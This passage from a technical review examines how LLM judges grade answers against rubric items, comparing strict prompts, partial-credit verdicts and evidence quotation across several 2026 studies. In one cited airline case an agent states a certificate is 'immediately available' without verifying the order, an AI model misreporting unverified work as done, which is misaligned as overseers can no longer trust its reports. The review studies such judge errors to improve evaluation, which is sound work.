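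The researchers also changed some of the judge models at the same time, and often required several runs to agree before raising a flag, so the effect of the wording alone is unknown. Judges using the reworded rubrics still caught all 570 severe failures in a test set, but those cases were deliberately obvious. Softer wording would be most likely to make judges miss borderline faults. In a criterion that awards credit, similar wording would have the opposite effect. A judge told to "pass unless the failure is clear" would credit the hedged refund answer and perhaps the 60-day one too.

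### Tests that measure only agreement

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, edited rubrics for student essays and instruction-following, adding background and three examples, of high, medium and low quality. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how the judge and people rank the answers. Giving every answer the same extra credit would not change tau, so the measure can miss leniency completely.

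For GPT-4o, the edits raised agreement on all 13 essay qualities tested, compared with asking about each quality separately without the edits. Agreement on word choice, for example, rose from 0.452 to 0.554. For Llama-3.1-70B, the same edits significantly raised agreement on two qualities and lowered it on three.

On instruction-following, which used yes-or-no questions much like rubric items, the edits made no significant difference for either judge (0.464 to 0.471 for GPT-4o and 0.445 to 0.426 for Llama). A likely reason, according to Huynh and colleagues, is that the instruction-following examples came with different questions, whereas the essay examples answered the same assignment as the essay being marked. For instance, an example of a good reply about earphone returns may not help a judge decide whether another reply gives the delivery charge.

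They also conclude that more complex rubrics lower agreement between the model and people. GPT-4o's agreement on overall essay scores was 0.437 under the most complicated rubric and 0.695 and 0.629 under two simpler ones. But each rubric belonged to a different essay assignment, so differences between the assignments may account for some of the gap.

Short examples inside a criterion seem to improve a judge's agreement with experts a little. In *ResearchRubrics*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had experts write 2,593 criteria for research reports produced by three AI systems. They tested the criteria with and without brief examples in brackets, and also tested versions that a language model had expanded with further qualifiers and examples. The table gives the judge's macro F1 against the experts' verdicts.

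| System that wrote the reports | No examples | Short examples | Expanded by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.508 |
| Gemini | 0.733 | 0.760 | 0.564 |
| OpenAI | 0.709 | 0.721 | 0.528 |

The examples raised macro F1 by between 1 and 3 points, while the expansion lowered it by about 20, to not far above chance. Sharma and colleagues think the expansion changed the meaning and emphasis of the criteria. If the experts had marked the reports against the original wording, a judge that faithfully applied the longer version would often disagree with them. Extra qualifiers would tend to make the judge too strict, and extra examples could make it too lenient, but macro F1 doesn't show which happened.

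A model can rewrite criteria without doing this much damage. Han and Kim had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite whole rubrics once and told it not to add anything new. Agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three of their datasets.

Han and Kim's main experiment tested whether disagreement between judges could be used to find unclear wording. Five judges from three companies first applied each part of a rubric to a set of practice items. The editing model then rewrote the parts that the judges disagreed on most, using the disputed items and the judges' reasons. As a control, it made the same kind of edit to an equal number of other parts, chosen at random. Han and Kim set their hypotheses and tests before collecting the results.

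On SummEval, a set of news summaries that people had scored from 1 to 5, the rewriting raised agreement between the judges from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Editing random parts had almost no effect, so the rewriting had changed wording that the judges interpreted in different ways. But agreement with the human experts didn't improve, changing by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021).

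On HealthBench, whose items are real met-or-not-met criteria, rewriting improved neither agreement between judges nor agreement with physicians. Agreement between judges changed by −0.012. Macro F1 against physicians fell by 0.023, a drop that wasn't significant after correction for multiple tests. The rewriting had affected only 15% of the HealthBench items, so any benefit would have been hard to detect. On the third dataset, which contains chatbot conversations, agreement between judges rose by 0.027, less than the threshold set in advance, and agreement with people barely changed.

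The refund criterion shows how judges could come to agree with each other but not with people. "Within 30 days" doesn't specify whether the period starts at purchase or at delivery. Suppose the judges split over a reply that says "30 days from delivery", and an editing model then adds "from delivery" to the criterion. The judges will now agree, but if the shop counts from purchase, they will be crediting a wrong answer. Disagreement between judges can show a rubric writer which words are unclear, but the writer still has to ask the shop what it meant.

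## What happens when "met" is defined strictly or a "partly met" verdict is added?

Rewording thousands of criteria is slow, so a developer may prefer to change the judge prompt's definition of "met", which applies to all of them. The developer can make the definition stricter or add a third verdict for answers that meet part of a criterion. A stricter definition usually reduces false credit, but it also leads the judge to deny credit for some criteria that answers do meet. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how lenient the judge was before. Tests of a third verdict have mostly measured the judge's agreement with people, so it is unclear whether adding one reduces false credit.

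### Definitions in use

Most judge prompts require an answer to express a criterion's content but not to copy its words. They differ in how they treat content that is only partly there or only implied. The table compares five prompts, the first from the training experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, the next two from Peng and colleagues, and the fourth from Sharma and colleagues. The fifth is from *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which uses it to check whether research reports cover facts and relationships taken from Wikipedia.

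| Prompt | What counts as met | Only part of the content | Only implied content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric-based training | Every part holds, though one example from a "such as" list is enough | Not met | No rule |
| RuVerBench, research reports | The answer clearly includes or adequately expresses the main content | Not met | No rule |
| RuVerBench, coding records | The agent clearly followed the requirement | No rule | No rule |
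| ResearchRubrics | All required elements are there, well developed and suitably detailed | Separate verdict | Not counted |
| DRBench Pro | The report states or clearly paraphrases the key elements | Separate verdict, later counted as not met | Not counted |

The reply "You have 30 days" fails the online shop's refund criterion under the first two prompts and partly meets it under the last two. The reply "Leave the box sealed, send it back within 30 days and we'll sort it out" is harder to judge. Under the first two prompts, the judge has to decide whether "sort it out" promises a refund. Under the DRBench Pro prompt, the judge may not use common sense to complete a claim, so the reply can at best partly meet the criterion.

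The coding prompt has the largest gap. Under it, the judge should pass an agent that clearly followed the requirement and fail one that clearly violated it, or that ignored it when it applied. An agent that follows a rule in eight places and breaks it in two arguably fits both descriptions. The people who labelled RuVerBench had fuller instructions. They needed positive evidence that the agent had met the criterion, and neither the absence of a violation nor the agent's plan to comply was enough. Some of the false credit on coding records may therefore arise because the prompt is looser than the labelling standard.

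A judge may not apply a definition even when it is clear. The training judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used were told to credit an item only if the answer met every part of it, yet they still credited many partial answers. The rule may have prevented many other errors, but the experiment didn't test judges without it.

### Strictness as a cut-off

A simple threshold model shows why the same strict instruction can help one judge and harm another. Suppose the judge reduces each answer to one number, the strength of the evidence that the answer meets the criterion, and returns "met" when this number is above a cut-off $c$. Suppose also that the number is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, centred at +1 for criteria that are truly met and at −1 for those that are truly unmet. The two distributions overlap, so no cut-off separates the groups completely.

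If $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below $z$, then

$$\text{true positive rate} = \Phi(1-c)$$

$$\text{false positive rate} = \Phi(-1-c)$$

| Cut-off | False positive rate | True positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 98% | 74% |
| −0.5 | 31% | 93% | 81% |
| 0 | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| +0.5 | 7% | 69% | 81% |
| +1 | 2% | 50% | 74% |

A stricter definition of "met" raises the judge's cut-off for giving credit. Consider a case where the cut-off rises by half a unit and the judge grades 100 criteria that are met and 100 that are not. A lenient judge whose cut-off starts at −0.5 makes about 15 fewer false positives but also stops crediting about 9 met criteria. For a calibrated judge, whose cut-off starts at 0, the change removes about 9 false positives and about 15 correct credits. The false positive rate falls for both judges, so looking at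 that rate alone would hide the calibrated judge's increase in total errors.

The model also shows how a stricter judge differs from a more capable one. If a more capable judge had curves further apart, at +1.5 and −1.5, a cut-off of 0 would give it a false positive rate of 7%, and it would credit 93% of the met criteria. The original judge could match that false positive rate by raising its cut-off to +0.5, but it would then credit only 69% of the met criteria.

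The best cut-off isn't always the one with the highest balanced accuracy. If a share $u$ of the criteria are unmet, and a false positive does $k$ times as much harm as a false negative, the cut-off that does the least total harm is

$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{k\,u}{1-u}$$

If half the criteria are unmet and the shop considers a false credit three times as harmful as a false refusal, the best cut-off is about +0.55, so the shop should prefer a judge that errs on the strict side. Tuning for plain accuracy can instead favor a lenient judge. In RuVerBench's coding half, only 17% of the criteria are unmet, and the formula gives a cut-off of about −0.79 when both errors are treated as equally harmful. A judge tuned for plain accuracy on that mix would credit about 42% of the unmet criteria.

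Real judges don't weigh evidence on a single scale, and the evidence for half-met answers is probably stronger than for other unmet ones. If it centres on 0 instead of −1, a judge with a cut-off of +0.5 will still credit 31% of half-met answers, compared with 7% of the other unmet ones.

### Strict and flexible prompts on RuVerBench

Peng and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They added a short paragraph to the default prompts and had six judges mark a fixed 20% of RuVerBench again. The strict version tells the judge to give credit only if the answer explicitly and completely meets the criterion, and to refuse it if the evidence is implicit, ambiguous, partial or missing a key detail. The flexible version tells the judge to look for the same meaning without insisting on exact keywords. The table shows the change in balanced accuracy, in points, under each version. Judges are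 listed from highest to lowest coding score on the full benchmark.

| Judge | Coding, strict | Coding, flexible | Research, strict | Research, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 | −4.0 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 | −2.5 | −1.3 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 | −2.9 | +2.4 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 | +1.0 | −0.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 | −2.6 | −2.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 | +0.4 | −0.7 |

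On coding records, the strict prompt hurt the three strongest judges and helped the three weakest, as the threshold model predicts if the weaker judges were too lenient under the default prompt. A judge's strength seems to have affected the direction of the change more than its size. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but this doesn't fit the strict-prompt results well, because Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, had the second-largest change.

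The changes were large enough to reverse the order of Qwen3.5-27B and Kimi K2.6. Adding them to the default scores on the full benchmark would raise Qwen from 74.0 to about 86 and lower Kimi from 84.3 to about 75, though these are rough estimates because the changes come from the subset. A team that picked its judge under one prompt and deployed it under another could end up with the worse of the two.

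The results for the prompts give only balanced accuracy, not separate false positive and false negative rates, but limits on how much those rates changed can be worked out. Balanced accuracy is the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones, so Qwen3.5-27B's gain of 11.8 points means that the two together rose by 23.6. A strict instruction shouldn't make a judge credit more of the met criteria. If it didn't, Qwen3.5-27B's false positive rate fell by at least 23.6 points. By the same reasoning, if the strict prompt didn't increase Kimi K2.6's false positives, that judge's true positive rate fell by at least 18.4 points. Both figures are averages over the four types of coding criterion. The strict prompt therefore probably removed a great deal of false credit from Qwen3.5-27B's verdicts and a great deal of correct credit from Kimi K2.6's.

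These numbers come from few items. If the subset has the same mix as the full benchmark, it contains only about 29 unmet coding criteria, and perhaps three of those concern planning. Since the four types count equally toward the score, one changed verdict on an unmet planning criterion would move the score by about 4 points. Three such changes would account for Qwen3.5-27B's entire gain. Repeated runs of the same judge varied by about a point or less, so random differences between runs don't fully explain the large changes. But a different 20% of the criteria might have given quite different results.

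The pattern of gains and losses supports the threshold model only weakly. In that model, balanced accuracy has a single peak, so a stricter prompt and a looser one can't both improve the same judge. Only one of the 12 combinations of judge and domain, Seed 2.0 Pro on coding, violates this prediction, but about three would if gains and losses were random.

The prompts had less effect on research reports, probably because the default prompt for reports already gives many of the same instructions. It already tells the judge to refuse credit for partial coverage, so the strict version mainly adds a ban on implied content and a rule for doubtful cases. The flexible version adds almost nothing, since the default already tells the judge to accept other wording and not to match keywords. Repeating those instructions still moved scores by up to 2.5 points. Most changes under the strict version were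 not much bigger, so they may have little to do with strictness.

### A harsh marker on two exams

In *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) had language models mark the work of 570 students on a practical university exam in computer vision, worth 35 points. The models awarded points for each question rather than yes-or-no verdicts, so the results are not false positive rates. Two people also marked every student, and the researchers measured how far each model's total was from the average of their two totals. The human markers differed by 2.61 points on average.

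The neutral prompt told the model to be strict but fair. The harsh version instead called the model a harsh teaching assistant, told it to give the minimum defensible score to incomplete, buggy or off-rubric work, and added, "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

The harsh prompt pushed 14 of the 17 open models out of the researchers' usable range, with average errors of 8 points or more. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B gave students an average of 0.00 out of 35. Larger models weren't reliably more likely to stay within the range. Closed models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed within it on this exam but marked less accurately. For example, GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

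The loss of accuracy came from the two sentences about withholding credit. When Habibullah and colleagues tested each sentence separately on three models, the prompt's first sentence changed each model's error by less than two points. The ban on partial credit alone made Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-Small-24B stop grading altogether. For Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the sentence about minimum scores was worse, with an average error of 15.55 points compared with 12.92 for the ban. Mistral-Small-24B was still off by 25.05 points when a gentler prompt called it fair but kept the other two sentences.

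One possible cause is a contradiction in the prompt, because the exam's rubric called for partial credit and the harsh instruction ruled it out. In two runs that the researchers checked by hand, the explanations listed partial credit for 20% and 43% of the submissions that scored zero. But removing the rubric's breakdown of marks, which should have eased the contradiction, made the marking worse in all five model families tested, so the cause is still unclear.

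A judge that marks items yes or no cannot give partial credit, so banning partial credit would only repeat the rule that every part of an item must be met. The collapse to zero may therefore not carry over to rubric items. The results from a second exam are more relevant because they show how the effect depends on the judge's starting point.

That exam, in machine learning, had 1,038 students and was worth about 65 points. The harsh prompt made ten of the same 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate. Under the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked too generously, and the more generous a model had been, the more the harsh prompt tended to help it (a correlation of −0.73 between generosity and the change in error, leaving out one model that stopped grading). Qwen3-Coder-480B had given students an average of 9.52 points too many, and the harsh prompt reduced that excess. On the first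 exam, no model had been more than 1.68 points too generous, and the harsh prompt improved none of them.

The effect of a lenient prompt also depended on the exam. It cut GPT-5.4's average error from 4.69 to 2.69 on the first exam, where the model had been marking 4.45 points too low, but raised it from 4.30 to 8.30 on the second. Habibullah and colleagues call such improvements accidental calibration. A developer could still use a strict prompt to correct a known bias, but would have to measure the bias on the task first and check it again when the task changes.

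The researchers also found that fine-tuning was a more dependable fix when human marks were available to train on. They fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, using the average of the two human marks as the target. On students left out of the training, average errors fell to between 1.75 and 2.01 points on the first exam and between 3.29 and 3.53 on the second. After training, the harsh prompt and two milder strict prompts changed the errors by no more than 0.32 points, compared with as much as 20 before. Both exams came from one university, and it is untested whether the training would protect a judge of ordinary rubric items.

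### Adding a "partly met" verdict

A judge with only two verdicts must give a half-met rubric item either full credit or none. A third verdict lets the judge mark it as partly met. In ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. They compared these verdicts with those of nine human experts, first as three classes and then with "partially" counted as "not". Macro F1 was 0.53 to 0.57 with three classes and 0.72 to 0.76 with two, a difference of 16 to 22 points depending on the judge and the system that wrote the report. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good answers from bad.

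Much of that difference is arithmetic. When "partly" and "not" become one class, every disagreement between those two verdicts disappears, and no new disagreement can arise. Suppose the experts and a judge mark the same 100 criteria like this:

| Experts' verdict | Judge says met | Judge says partly met | Judge says not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met (50) | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| Partly met (20) | 6 | 8 | 6 |
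| Not met (30) | 2 | 6 | 22 |

Agreement between people and the judge, measured by macro F1, rises from 0.66 with three classes to 0.84 when "partly" is counted as "not met". The verdicts are the same in both calculations, so the increase doesn't show that the middle option confused the judge, or that people and judges would agree more if the prompt never offered it.

In the example, the judge credits 8 of the 50 criteria that the experts didn't consider met, a false positive rate of 16%. Three-way labels could split that rate into about 7% (2 of 30) for criteria that the answer doesn't meet at all and 30% (6 of 20) for partly met ones. A developer worried about partial answers needs the 30% figure, which a two-way test can't provide. The agreement scores for ResearchRubrics don't provide it either, because macro F1 mixes cases where the judge is too lenient with cases where it is too strict.

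Huang and colleagues found the same kind of difference in DRBench Pro. They had people label 3,695 verdicts on 12 research reports and counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied" for both the people and the judges.

| Judge | Macro F1, two classes | Macro F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.893 | 0.806 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.865 | 0.630 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 0.840 | 0.718 |

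DeepSeek V4 Pro beats Qwen 3.8 Max with two classes but loses to it with three. DeepSeek probably had most trouble telling "partly" from "not", and those errors don't matter when the two verdicts count the same. Qwen probably made more of its errors between "satisfied" and the two lower verdicts. Those errors affect the final score, but we can't tell from these figures whether they were false credits or false refusals.

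People can apply a middle verdict consistently if its definition is specific. The two people who labelled each DRBench Pro item agreed closely on the three-way labels, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.841 before their disagreements were resolved. Their guide reserved "partially satisfied" for reports that cover a substantive part of the requirement but omit an essential detail or qualification. Discussing the general topic wasn't enough. For example, one criterion was about graphical tiles in versions of the computer game Hack, and a report that discussed graphical tiles in a different game was labelled "not satisfied". By contrast, the judge prompt for ResearchRubrics allows "partially satisfied" for content that is merely "lacking depth", which leaves much more to the judge's discretion.

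Neither benchmark tested whether the third verdict reduces false credit. In both, the two-way scores come from verdicts that judges chose from three options. Neither compared these with the same judge's verdicts on the same answers when it had only "met" and "not met" as options.

In the threshold model, a third verdict gives the judge two cut-offs, say −0.5 and +0.5, with "partly met" in between. If the developer then counts "partly met" as "not met", only the upper cut-off matters. Compared with a two-way judge whose cut-off was 0, the false positive rate falls from 16% to 7% and the true positive rate from 84% to 69%. The extra verdict would therefore work much like a strict prompt, and would likewise make an already calibrated judge reject more items that the answer has met. The judge might do better than this if the extra option made it check more carefully for missing elements, but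 that is speculation.

### Half credit and contradictions

A developer can also give "partly met" half a point, as Sharma and colleagues do in their main scores. In the threshold model, unmet criteria then get 19% of their credit on average and met ones 81%, which is slightly worse than a single cut-off at 0. But this comparison assumes that partial answers deserve nothing. If the shop thinks the time limit alone is useful to a customer, half a point for "You have 30 days" may be the right score rather than false credit.

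Giving half credit for partly met items raised the scores of all three research systems in ResearchRubrics. Gemini's rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, OpenAI's from 59.7% to 66.4% and Perplexity's from 48.7% to 56.6%. Perplexity, the lowest scorer, gained the most, so its gap with Gemini shrank from 12.8 points to 11.1. False credit has a similar effect on scores. Readers comparing two published results should first check that both treat partial answers the same way.

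Three verdicts still don't distinguish an answer that omits the refund rule from one that gets it wrong. Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, add a fourth verdict for this purpose. Their benchmark, GAMUT, has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. The judge decides whether an answer meets, partially meets, misses or contradicts each item. For items of equal importance, the score is

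$$s = \frac{M + 0.5P - 2C}{M + P + S + 2C}$$

where $M$, $P$, $S$ and $C$ are the numbers of items that the answer meets, partially meets, misses and contradicts. (The final score combines three levels of importance, with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.)

Suppose the shop's rubric has ten such items. A reply that meets six, partially meets two and omits the other two scores 70%. If it gives a false time limit instead of leaving out the real one, an omission becomes a contradiction and the score drops to 5/11, or 45%. With this penalty, a cautious reply scores well above a confidently wrong one, which makes sense for a customer who might rely on the 60-day figure.

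The same penalty makes some judge errors change the score more. If the judge credits the missing time limit by mistake, the reply's score rises from 70% to 80%. If it credits the false time limit, the score rises from 45% to 80%. So a developer who adopts this scheme needs to know how often the judge overlooks contradictions, separately from its overall false positive rate.

GAMUT's results also give a rough idea of how many items a judge could wrongly credit in full. Its main judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated between 9% and 14% of the items as partially met for each of the 14 models tested. The share of fully met items varied far more, from 14.2% for Llama 3.2 11B to 55.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro's own answers. If a judge gave full credit for every partially met item, Llama's share would rise by nearly two-thirds, to 23.4%, and Gemini's by about a fifth, to 66.7%.

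One judge can still be much more generous than another when both have a "partially meets" verdict available. Chen and colleagues had two other models mark the same answers with the same rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 gave every system a score within 1.8 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but Qwen3-VL 235B, a smaller open model, scored them all about 4 to 11 points higher than Gemini did. The comparison includes no human verdicts, so it can't prove that the Qwen model was wrong and the other two right.

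## Does making the judge quote its evidence prevent false credit?

A strict definition of "met" still relies on the judge to notice what an answer leaves out. A developer can also require the judge to quote the words that earn the credit, so that a program or a person can check them against the answer. This exposes some false credit, especially for content that the answer never states. But an accurate quotation proves only that the answer contains the quoted words. There seems to be no published test of how much quoting reduces false credit on rubric items.

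### The procedure, step by step

For the online shop's refund criterion, the procedure has five steps:

1. The rubric writer lists the elements, which here are the condition (unopened), the time limit (30 days) and the remedy (a full refund).
2. For each element, the judge copies a passage from the answer word for word, or reports that there is none.
3. A program searches the answer for each passage.
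4. The judge reads each passage in context and decides whether it establishes the element.
5. A program marks the criterion as met only if every element passes.

| Answer | Condition | Time limit | Remedy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We do have a return policy. You can read it on our website." | None | None | None | Fails at step 2 |
| "You have 30 days." | None | "You have 30 days" | None | Fails at step 2 |
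| "You can probably get all your money back on an unopened item, if you act within about a month." | "on an unopened item" | "within about a month" | "You can probably get all your money back" | Fails at step 4 |
| "You can return unopened items within 60 days for a full refund." | "unopened items" | "within 60 days" | "for a full refund" | Fails at step 4 |
| "Unopened items get store credit, and faulty ones get a full refund within 30 days." | "Unopened items" | "within 30 days" | "a full refund" | Fails at step 4, but only if the judge reads the whole sentence |
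| "Yes. If the box is still sealed, send it back within 30 days and we'll refund everything you paid." | "If the box is still sealed" | "within 30 days" | "we'll refund everything you paid" | Met |

These results assume that the judge does its part properly. Step 3 catches one possible error, where the judge alters the answer while copying it. For example, the judge might replace the answer's 60 days with the correct rule, "within 30 days", and the program would not find those words in the answer. The program must search only the answer, because "full refund" also appears in the criterion.

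Quotations expose a missing element only if the judge has to provide one for each element of the criterion. If one quotation is enough for the whole criterion, the judge can copy "You can return unopened items for a full refund" and overlook the missing time limit. One of the judges that Peng and colleagues tested credited a table row with missing fields, and it could have quoted that row accurately.

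### Mention is not fulfilment

In about 70% of the false credits that Mahmoud and colleagues classified, the answer met only part of a compound criterion or left something unstated, so a careful search for the missing element should find nothing. In the rest, the answer was on the right subject, so the judge would have a real passage to quote. Step 2 could therefore expose at most roughly 70% of these false credits, and fewer if the judge quotes an irrelevant passage instead of reporting none. It might quote "we'll sort it out" as the promise of a refund, though a reviewer could then at least see what the credit was based on.

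A genuine quotation often doesn't fully support the claim it accompanies. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and told them to support each claim with a verbatim quotation from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 gave a genuine quotation for 98.0% of its claims, but a model judge found that the quotations fully supported only 37.1%. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 98.3% and 75.6%. Most of the remaining claims were partly supported.

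The models in that test were writing answers rather than marking them, but the result also suggests that a judge that must quote its evidence may be too strict. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Opus 5's claims with full support rose to 85.1%. The guidelines had often supported the claim, but the model had quoted too little of them. If a judge does the same, the answer will lose credit it deserves at step 4, unless the judge can read the surrounding text or choose another passage.

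When a judge grades an agent's work, it may also quote the wrong source. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes an airline task in which the agent said that a certificate was "immediately available" without verifying the order, and reports that one judge passed the run. That judge could have quoted the agent's statement accurately, but the statement doesn't show that the agent verified the order. If a criterion requires an action, the quotation should come from the record of what the agent's tools did.

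A second model could take over step 4. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested fact-checkers on 300 claims after replacing the real evidence with material about other claims. A judge with 9 billion parameters still reached a verdict on 43 of the claims. A procedure with separate auditors of the same size reached one on 38, a difference that could be due to chance. With a 27-billion-parameter auditor, the number fell to 25, but the larger model working alone reached a verdict on only 21. The extra check seems to have helped only when the auditor was a larger model, and using that model as the judge worked at least as well.

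A program should carry out step 5 because a judge may ignore its own evidence. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), judges listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. When a judge took one side despite conflicting evidence, it had usually listed evidence against that side, although two open-weight judges did so less often. A judge might similarly report no passage for the time limit and then call the refund criterion met.

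### When a quotation fails the check

Nagl (2026), in *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges*, surveys the marking of law exams and proposes a design in which the judge must quote a passage for every credit and code confirms that the passage exists. A failed check counts as an error by the grading system, never as a deduction from the student's mark, and leads to another run, an abstention or a decision by the examiner.

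Nagl separates three questions: whether the passage exists, whether it means in context what the judge says it means, and whether it justifies the points. A text search can settle only the first. A student may state a legal rule only to reject it. Similarly, a chatbot might write, "You'd expect a full refund within 30 days on unopened items, but we only give store credit." That reply contains all three elements of the refund criterion but contradicts the rule. In Nagl's design, the examiner must still answer the second and third questions. The full set of safeguards has not yet been tested.

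The search also needs a rule for small differences between the quotation and the answer. Zhang and colleagues accept changes in case, minor symbols and formatting, and they allow an ellipsis in the middle of a quotation. Ellipses are risky for compound criteria. From the store-credit answer in the table, a judge could quote "Unopened items get ... a full refund within 30 days". Both parts appear in the answer in that order, but together they state a rule that isn't in it. A safer program would reject ellipses or show the judge the full sentence at step 4.

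Treating a failed check as "not met" would be especially harsh with a weak judge. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations passed Zhang and colleagues' check, compared with 98.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. A criterion with three elements needs three valid quotations. If errors were independent, Haiku would supply all three only 33% of the time, and Sonnet 97%. These figures are only illustrative, because copying from a short chatbot reply should be easier than copying from medical guidelines.

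Automatic rules for checking a judge's evidence can overturn sound verdicts. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) used rules that accepted a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" only if the judge had labelled at least one passage as pointing the same way. For "supported", the judge also had to report that the evidence covered the claim. In one set-up, the system wrongly answered "not enough information" on 34 claims, even though it had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge had abstained on 15 of those 33, and the rules had overturned its verdict on the other 18. On a set of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six points, to 65.0%.

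In one case, the judge correctly reasoned that a passage refuted a claim about Labor Day, but entered "supported" as its verdict. This mismatch triggered a rule that changed the verdict to "not enough information", which was also wrong. Running the judge again might have corrected the verdict. These rules checked the judge's labels, not the wording of quotations, but the same problem arises whenever a program turns a failed check into a verdict.

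*Retrieved but Not Read* (Walters, Chen and Toni, 2026) studied whether the web pages that models cite support the models' answers, and it used code to check a judge's quotations. A program graded whatever it could settle mechanically, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked many of the remaining cases. The model read the cited page without seeing the reply and had to support each finding with an exact quotation, which code then looked up. It could pass a citation but not fail one. Adverse findings and unverified quotations went to people, who graded 4,108 answers by hand over the whole study.

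In a blind audit, a human agreed with 181 of the model's 194 passes and rejected the other 13 (about 7%), even though each pass had required a verified quotation.

This design mainly protects against wrongful refusals, because no model can refuse credit by itself. Walters and colleagues needed that protection because they were counting unfaithful citations and didn't want to accuse a model wrongly. A developer worried about false credit would need people to check the passes instead, or at least a large sample of them, which could mean much more work when most criteria are met. Walters and colleagues did audit some of their passes.

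### The judge can quote only what it sees

In a related experiment with RubricCraft, the rubric-writing system tested on spreadsheets, Hasanbeig and colleagues varied the evidence the judge received, not what it quoted. The judge graded GPT-6 Astra's workbooks for 242 tasks three times from files that contained formulas but no calculated values, and three times from copies that Excel had recalculated.

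When the values were missing, 16.5% of the workbooks graded with RubricCraft's finished rubrics got different pass-or-fail verdicts across the three gradings. Recalculation reduced this to 9.1% and also reduced false passes. Two other versions of the rubrics showed similar gains in stability. The simpler comparison rubrics showed no clear change (an increase of 1.2 points, 95% confidence interval −2.9 to 5.0).

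In one of three gradings of a correct model, the judge mistook a gross profit figure left over from the original workbook for the submitted result and gave the model 1.6 out of 4. In the other two, it worked through the formulas and gave the model 4. The judge gave a bond model full marks when it had only the formulas. When it had calculated values, it gave the model 2.7 on the same rubric and identified both errors, including a gain of $15,825 that should have been $825.

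Requiring quotations wouldn't have supplied the missing values. The judge could have quoted the old gross profit figure exactly, and a program that searched all the material for the quotation would have found it. Stable verdicts also aren't necessarily accurate. After recalculation, verdicts under the comparison rubrics were about as stable as those under RubricCraft's, but more of the incorrect workbooks passed.

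### Requirements that no single passage can prove

The refund criterion suits quotation because each element fits in a few words. Other criteria concern a whole paragraph or a whole answer. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, built a system called RULERS that asks for different evidence for different kinds of criteria:

| Kind of criterion | Evidence required |
|---|---|
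| A claim, an example or a grammar error | A quotation from a named sentence |
| Organization or the development of an argument | A paragraph and a supporting quotation from it |
| Tone, creativity or overall flow | A short statement about the whole text, with representative passages |
| A subjective judgment that no short quotation can justify | A decision with lower confidence, or a flag for human review |

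Representative passages are weak evidence that an answer meets a criterion that applies to the whole text. If a rubric says that every sentence must be polite, quoting three polite sentences doesn't prove that the others are polite too. The judge should search for a rude sentence instead.

The same applies when a criterion requires something to be absent, such as "Does not give a time limit other than 30 days." No passage can prove that a wrong limit is absent, so the judge has to quote a violation to refuse credit. This protects the answer from an invented fault but doesn't prevent false credit, because a judge that overlooks a wrong limit will still pass the answer. Nagl asks for a reason instead of a quotation when the point is an omission.

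Requiring a fixed number of quotations can also lead a judge to offer weak ones when the text contains nothing suitable. The RULERS scoring prompt requires an exact number for each broad trait, such as content or organization. It includes an instruction to lower confidence when suitable quotations are lacking, but a yes-or-no verdict leaves the judge no way to express low confidence. The judge should always be allowed to reply "no passage."

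Requiring quotations also increases token use. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, RULERS used between 2.5 and 3.8 times as many tokens per text as CheckEval, a checklist method that requires no verified quotations. On one set of essays, RULERS used about 4,812 tokens per text and CheckEval used 1,255. Some of the increase comes from the paragraph summaries and short score justifications that RULERS also requires. A brief explanation for each verdict uses fewer tokens. In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) have the judge cite evidence in one or two sentences, but they warn that a model may produce such explanations after the fact to justify its verdict.

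### Comparing the same judge with and without quotations

Hong and colleagues removed the quotation requirement and its checks from RULERS and kept the rest of the system as similar as possible. Agreement with human scores fell on all four of their datasets, by 0.02 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but each drop on its own is small enough to be chance.

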